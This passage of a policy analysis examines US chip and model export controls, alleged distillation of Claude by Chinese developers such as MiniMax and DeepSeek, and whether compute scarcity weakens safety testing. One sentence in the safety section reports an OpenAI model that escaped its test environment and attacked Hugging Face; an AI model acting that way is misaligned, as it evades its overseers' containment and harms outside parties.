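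OpenAI showed users only a summary of its o1 model's reasoning, which also weakens the accusation about R1, because DeepSeek could not simply have copied the full reasoning. It could have copied final answers, or used OpenAI's models to check its own work. Distillation also can't explain the engineering that let DeepSeek train on slower chips. It probably explains how Chinese developers catch up on particular skills, such as coding, better than it explains how they came to have good models at all.

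### Closing access to the models

American companies have been tightening access to their models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Later that month the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share the government's information with the companies and look for ways to punish those responsible. China called the allegations groundless.

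A more reliable defence is to keep the strongest models from the public, since nobody can distil a model they can't reach. The US order of June 2026 that temporarily closed Anthropic's Fable to foreigners would have had this effect, whatever its purpose. Anthropic also lost paying customers because of the order, so a company is unlikely to go that far by choice.

One of Reuters' sources said these defences helped to delay GLM-5.5. If that is right, Z.ai had also come to rely on American models, although Anthropic did not name Z.ai in February.

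Distillation costs so little that a developer's use of it is weak evidence of its motive. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens each, and it paid US$15 per million tokens, a typical price for one of Claude's mid-range models, the answers would have cost about US$390,000. MiniMax spent US$297 million on research in the first half of 2026. Both a company seeking profit and one racing towards AGI with too few chips would find distillation hard to resist at that price.

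Of the three companies, Anthropic accused MiniMax, which depends heavily on selling apps and API access, of by far the most copying, and DeepSeek of the least. This would fit with DeepSeek caring more about finding its own methods, because copying a rival's answers is a poor way to overtake it. But Anthropic could count only the accounts it caught, and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models more. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had asked Claude for acceptable ways to answer politically sensitive questions, including ones about dissidents and Party leaders. DeepSeek may have wanted these answers because it needs them to pass China's content tests.

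## Does a developer's motive change how it responds to controls?

DeepSeek and MiniMax have different owners, customers and stated aims, yet Anthropic accused both of copying from Claude. A shortage of compute may explain more of what developers do than their motives do. The table shows how a developer with each motive would be expected to respond to four changes in US policy, and how well developers' actions fit those expectations.

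| | Ban on the best chips | Limits on rented compute | Entity List designation | Looser chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Buy the best value and cut research that costs too much. Fits chip choices, but research spending has risen | Raise prices and trim expansion. Fits Alibaba so far | Sell wherever the law allows. Fits Z.ai | Buy Nvidia chips where they are the better value. Fits |
| Service to state goals | Train on Chinese chips despite the cost, and seek state money. Mostly a poor fit | Bring work home early. Poor fit: companies rented abroad while they could | Rely on public customers. Poor fit: Z.ai's on-premise business shrank | Keep buying Chinese chips. Poor fit: officials had to hold back orders for Nvidia's |
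| Building AGI | Pay almost any price for fast chips. Partly fits DeepSeek | Put training before customers. Too early to tell | Find other chips and continue research. Fits Z.ai, but so does profit | Buy the fastest chips for training. Fits, but so does profit |

Service to the state fits the evidence worst. Profit and AGI are harder to tell apart as motives, because a developer pursuing either needs both money and a strong model. The two differ most in what a company gives up first under export controls. A company seeking profit would be expected to keep serving its paying customers and to delay its next model if training costs more than the model is likely to earn, while one seeking AGI would put the next model first.

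A developer's motive should also affect when it stops competing at the frontier. 01.AI and Baichuan both stopped, as expected if they were seeking profit, but they faced much richer rivals and might have stopped even without export controls.

Many other responses make sense for any company short of compute. Even training on Chinese chips, which looks most like loyalty to Beijing, has a commercial explanation. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips (Gordon 2026, *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*). Meituan may have wanted to please officials, but it may also have wanted cheap chips. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that a developer could buy ten Chinese chips for the price of one from Nvidia.

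Moonshot has done nearly the opposite. Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information (cited in KIberblick, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026). Moonshot was reportedly seeking more of them from European cloud companies shortly before the November rule (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026).

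No frontier developer has left China, but this is weak evidence of loyalty, because the US and Chinese governments have made leaving difficult even for a company that cares only about profit. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries are still subject to the US chip restrictions, as Liu (2026) explained in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*. Moving the headquarters abroad might avoid those restrictions, but it did not free Manus from Beijing's control.

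### MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek

| | MiniMax | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Founder, through extra votes | Eight shareholders acting together | Liang Wenfeng |
| Relevant customers | Mostly foreign | Businesses, public bodies and foreign governments | API customers and many free users |
| Measure likely to hurt most | Limits on rented compute | Entity List | Chip ban |
| Motive that fits best | Profit | Profit | AGI, with growing commercial pressure |

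MiniMax trains on rented chips. Its research spending rose 139 per cent in the first half of 2026, to US$297 million, which MiniMax attributed mainly to cloud services for training. All its staff together cost US$69 million, so at least US$228 million of the research spending went on other things. If MiniMax had spent all of that on renting Nvidia B300s at the late November price:

US$7.19 × 24 hours × 181 days ≈ US$31,200 per chip

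US$228 million ÷ US$31,200 ≈ 7,300 chips

That is about 22 times the November rule's limit of roughly 330 B200s, since a B300 scores about the same as a B200. The limit seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, as Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping those customers' computing separate from that of other customers.

MiniMax hasn't said how much of its rented compute is outside China. It rents some from Alibaba's cloud under an agreement that runs until the end of 2028. If Alibaba runs short of chips, MiniMax will compete with Qwen for them.

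So far MiniMax has not behaved like a company preparing to leave the frontier. It cut selling costs by 18 per cent while more than doubling its research spending. It had US$1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June and has since raised about US$2 billion more. This behaviour still fits the profit motive, because investors bought the shares hoping for growth. To keep its foreign customers, MiniMax could let foreign hosts run more of its open models. The rule presumably wouldn't apply, because each host would be serving its own customers, but MiniMax would earn less.

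For now, Beijing is less of an obstacle to these sales. After MiniMax and DeepSeek registered their models for overseas use, an account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could continue commercialising "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

Z.ai is the best test of whether US pressure drives companies towards the Chinese state, because it has been on the Entity List since January 2025. Reuters reported that by late March state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had all put money into the company, which at first seemed to show this effect. But state investors had also backed Z.ai before it was added to the list, and it later raised money from the public in Hong Kong and shifted towards API sales.

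Z.ai has even used US restrictions to find customers. It announced GLM-5.2 days after US officials cut off many foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest models, and wrote that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". It is now courting governments that want AI they can run themselves. Its customers may be governments, but exploiting a competitor's weakness is ordinary business behavior.

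DeepSeek reportedly trains in China on chips it owns, so the rule on rented compute should affect it less than the chip ban does. It has responded by pricing B300 servers, ordering Huawei chips in bulk and raising money, some of it from state-backed investors. The fundraising terms are designed to keep Liang in control. They are the clearest sign of his motive, since a founder who cared only about the value of his shares would have less reason to restrict investors' votes.

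Controls can nevertheless change how a company behaves without changing what its founder wants. The chip shortage has made DeepSeek more like its rivals. Liang needed money for computing power, and raising it brought a finance chief and plans for a stock market listing.

A better test of the three companies will come after 17 February 2027, when data centres will need a licence to keep serving Chinese developers above the limit. If compute becomes much scarcer, MiniMax should give priority to its paying customers and DeepSeek to training its models. If MiniMax instead turned customers away to finish a model on time, that would count against the simple explanation that it is driven by profit.

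### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls often consider the developers' motives irrelevant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's staff seemed to be curious researchers who wanted to make useful technology. He supported the controls anyway, because DeepSeek is subject to an authoritarian government that could use powerful AI to gain military dominance. Amodei has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but his argument is supported by Beijing's power over companies in which it owns no shares.

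Kyle Chan supports the controls, but with more reservations. He told Congress that they were "a critical policy tool" but worked best when selective, and that the US should put most of its effort into improving its own AI.

The strongest evidence that the controls work is the difference in computing power. Luong compares two of the largest models of 2025. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 33 times the roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Chinese engineers told Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote about the July conference in Shanghai for Asia Society, that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. He also cites projections from Congress that China will be able to make a chip equivalent to Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after Nvidia began shipping it.

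Critics can reply that Chinese developers also have less money, and that they are only months behind despite this large gap in computing power. The main disagreement is over how much those months matter. Amodei argued that a temporary lead could become a lasting one if AI helps to build better AI. Kristy Loke, writing for Asia Society, says that Beijing, through its strategy of openness, rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. She thinks the United States is paying too little attention to cost, access and influence abroad. Amodei's argument becomes much stronger if AI begins to speed up its own development substantially, but if progress stays gradual, a company with more users may gain more than one with a slightly better model.

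The military argument for the controls also applies whatever the developers want. The Chinese army can download an open model without its developer's help, so a chip shortage that weakens DeepSeek's next model also weakens what the army can download. But the controls offer limited protection, because many military tasks don't need the best model. Luong argues that the controls restrict chips for training frontier models but are poorly suited to stopping the spread of AI through factories and robots. They are probably also poorly suited to stopping the use of a small model in a drone. They are more likely to limit uses that need the strongest models, such as advanced hacking.

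### The case against them

Critics say that the controls push commercial companies towards the state, create customers for Chinese chipmakers and cost American companies sales. The first claim has the weakest support. State investors put money into Z.ai soon after its designation and later into DeepSeek, but both companies had other reasons to raise money. Graylin found that companies planning to expand abroad often resist state shareholders.

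The evidence about chipmakers is better. According to Chan, the controls have pushed developers to work with Huawei and Cambricon on models and chips that work together without American technology. He also reports that Chinese factories aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that Meituan's training run on Chinese chips "would have been inconceivable in October 2022".

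Supporters of the controls can answer that Huawei's output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's, and that Beijing held back purchases of Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed them. Lifting the controls now might therefore win back few customers. But this is little evidence that imposing them was wise, since American policy helped convince Beijing that it could not rely on Nvidia.

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He had an interest in selling more chips, but Chinese internet companies' large orders in 2026 suggest that much of the demand remained.

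Nvidia loses less than the value of those orders because it can sell some of the chips elsewhere. The November rule also protects some American business by exempting companies with American parents from the new licence requirement in five countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

Restrictions on models may damage trust in American companies more than restrictions on chips do. Chen told Gordon that the order closing Anthropic's models to foreigners had "really backfired", because governments such as Singapore's and India's could no longer be sure of keeping their access. It is too early to tell how many of these governments will switch to Chinese models.

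Graylin himself thinks the controls are "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". He argues that they hamper Chinese developers, but that each further restriction achieves less because companies have adapted to the chip shortage. Even if Washington reversed a rule, a Chinese developer that had rewritten its software for Huawei's chips would have less reason to return to American ones.

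The developers' motives matter more to the case against the controls. If they mainly want profit, many would keep buying American chips as long as both governments allowed it, and the United States would keep some influence over them. Selling chips to companies loyal to the Chinese state would give the United States much less influence, because they would switch to Chinese suppliers as soon as they could. The evidence that most developers prefer Nvidia therefore makes the controls' drawbacks look larger, though it does not show that they outweigh the benefits.

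### Does scarce compute lead to less safety testing?

Several people Graylin spoke to in Shanghai argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese developers have more compute, because a company short of resources is more likely to cut corners on safety. The argument is plausible, but it also suits companies that want more chips.

Ordinary safety tests need little compute. Suppose a developer puts a million questions to its model and processes 10,000 tokens for each one, or 10 billion in total. DeepSeek says that one of its clusters processes 155 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, the tests would take:

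10 billion ÷ 155 trillion × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6 seconds

The real figure would be higher, because much of DeepSeek's traffic is probably repeated text that takes little compute to process. Even if the tests took a hundred times as long, they would occupy the cluster for under ten minutes. A developer can still rent some American chips abroad without a licence, and 330 B200s would be enough for a lot of testing.

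A shortage could do more harm to safety research. Developing a way to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests may require many training runs, which compete with work on the next product. The shortage also forces engineers to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. A developer that is already late may not want to wait for test results.

More compute would improve safety only if developers spent some of it on safety work. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as regulatory compliance and give safety research little priority. Unless that changes, they would probably use most extra chips to build new models and serve customers. American companies have had safety failures despite having far more compute. In the same Asia Society report, Triolo mentions an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

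Z.ai may be a counterexample. It held back the weights of GLM-5.4 for safety work while it was short of compute, although holding them back could also make it more money by keeping it the only seller. No public data compare developers' safety testing before and after they lost access to chips, so the claim remains largely untested.

Independent testing might improve safety more than extra chips would. Triolo describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institution, as perhaps China's most technically capable tester of frontier models. But he found little public evidence that it can require developers to hand over their models before release. The laboratory also trains its own models, so developers might worry about showing their work to a competitor.

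### Could removal from US lists win cooperation?

Graylin's Chinese contacts most often asked for removal from US lists. He proposes a trial in which Washington conditionally removes a few of the less sensitive companies. The two countries would also agree on common terms for reporting AI incidents and on mutually recognised safety tests. His precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships without requiring the two navies to trust each other.

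How much the United States gives up by removing a company from a list depends on the list. Leaving the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies would help Alibaba and Tencent do business with Americans, but would not let them buy chips that BIS restricts. Taking Z.ai off the Entity List would let it buy more American technology, though the general limits on advanced chips would still apply. Graylin acknowledges the sceptics' objection that removal gives Chinese companies real capability in return for mere goodwill, an objection that is much stronger for the Entity List than for the Defense Department's list.

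Alibaba would gain from removal from the Entity List, but it can't commit the Chinese government to share information about AI incidents. It could offer what it controls, such as access for outside testers or checks on its cloud customers. A company seeking profit would have good reason to keep such a promise if Washington could put it back on the list. Removal would give MiniMax no reason to cooperate, because it is not on the list.

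An earlier case gives the idea some support. BIS's Unverified List covers buyers whose use of American goods it has been unable to check. In August 2023 it took 27 Chinese organisations off the list after completing its checks on them. The organisations gained something for allowing inspections, and BIS could verify what it got in return. However, the Unverified List is milder than the Entity List, and checking where a machine is used is easier than checking what a developer does with a model.

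On 24 November 2026, however, the Commerce Department added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions and six companies linked to Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Officials said the companies posed a significant risk of diverting advanced chips. Policymakers would now have to address that accusation before including Alibaba in any trial of delisting.
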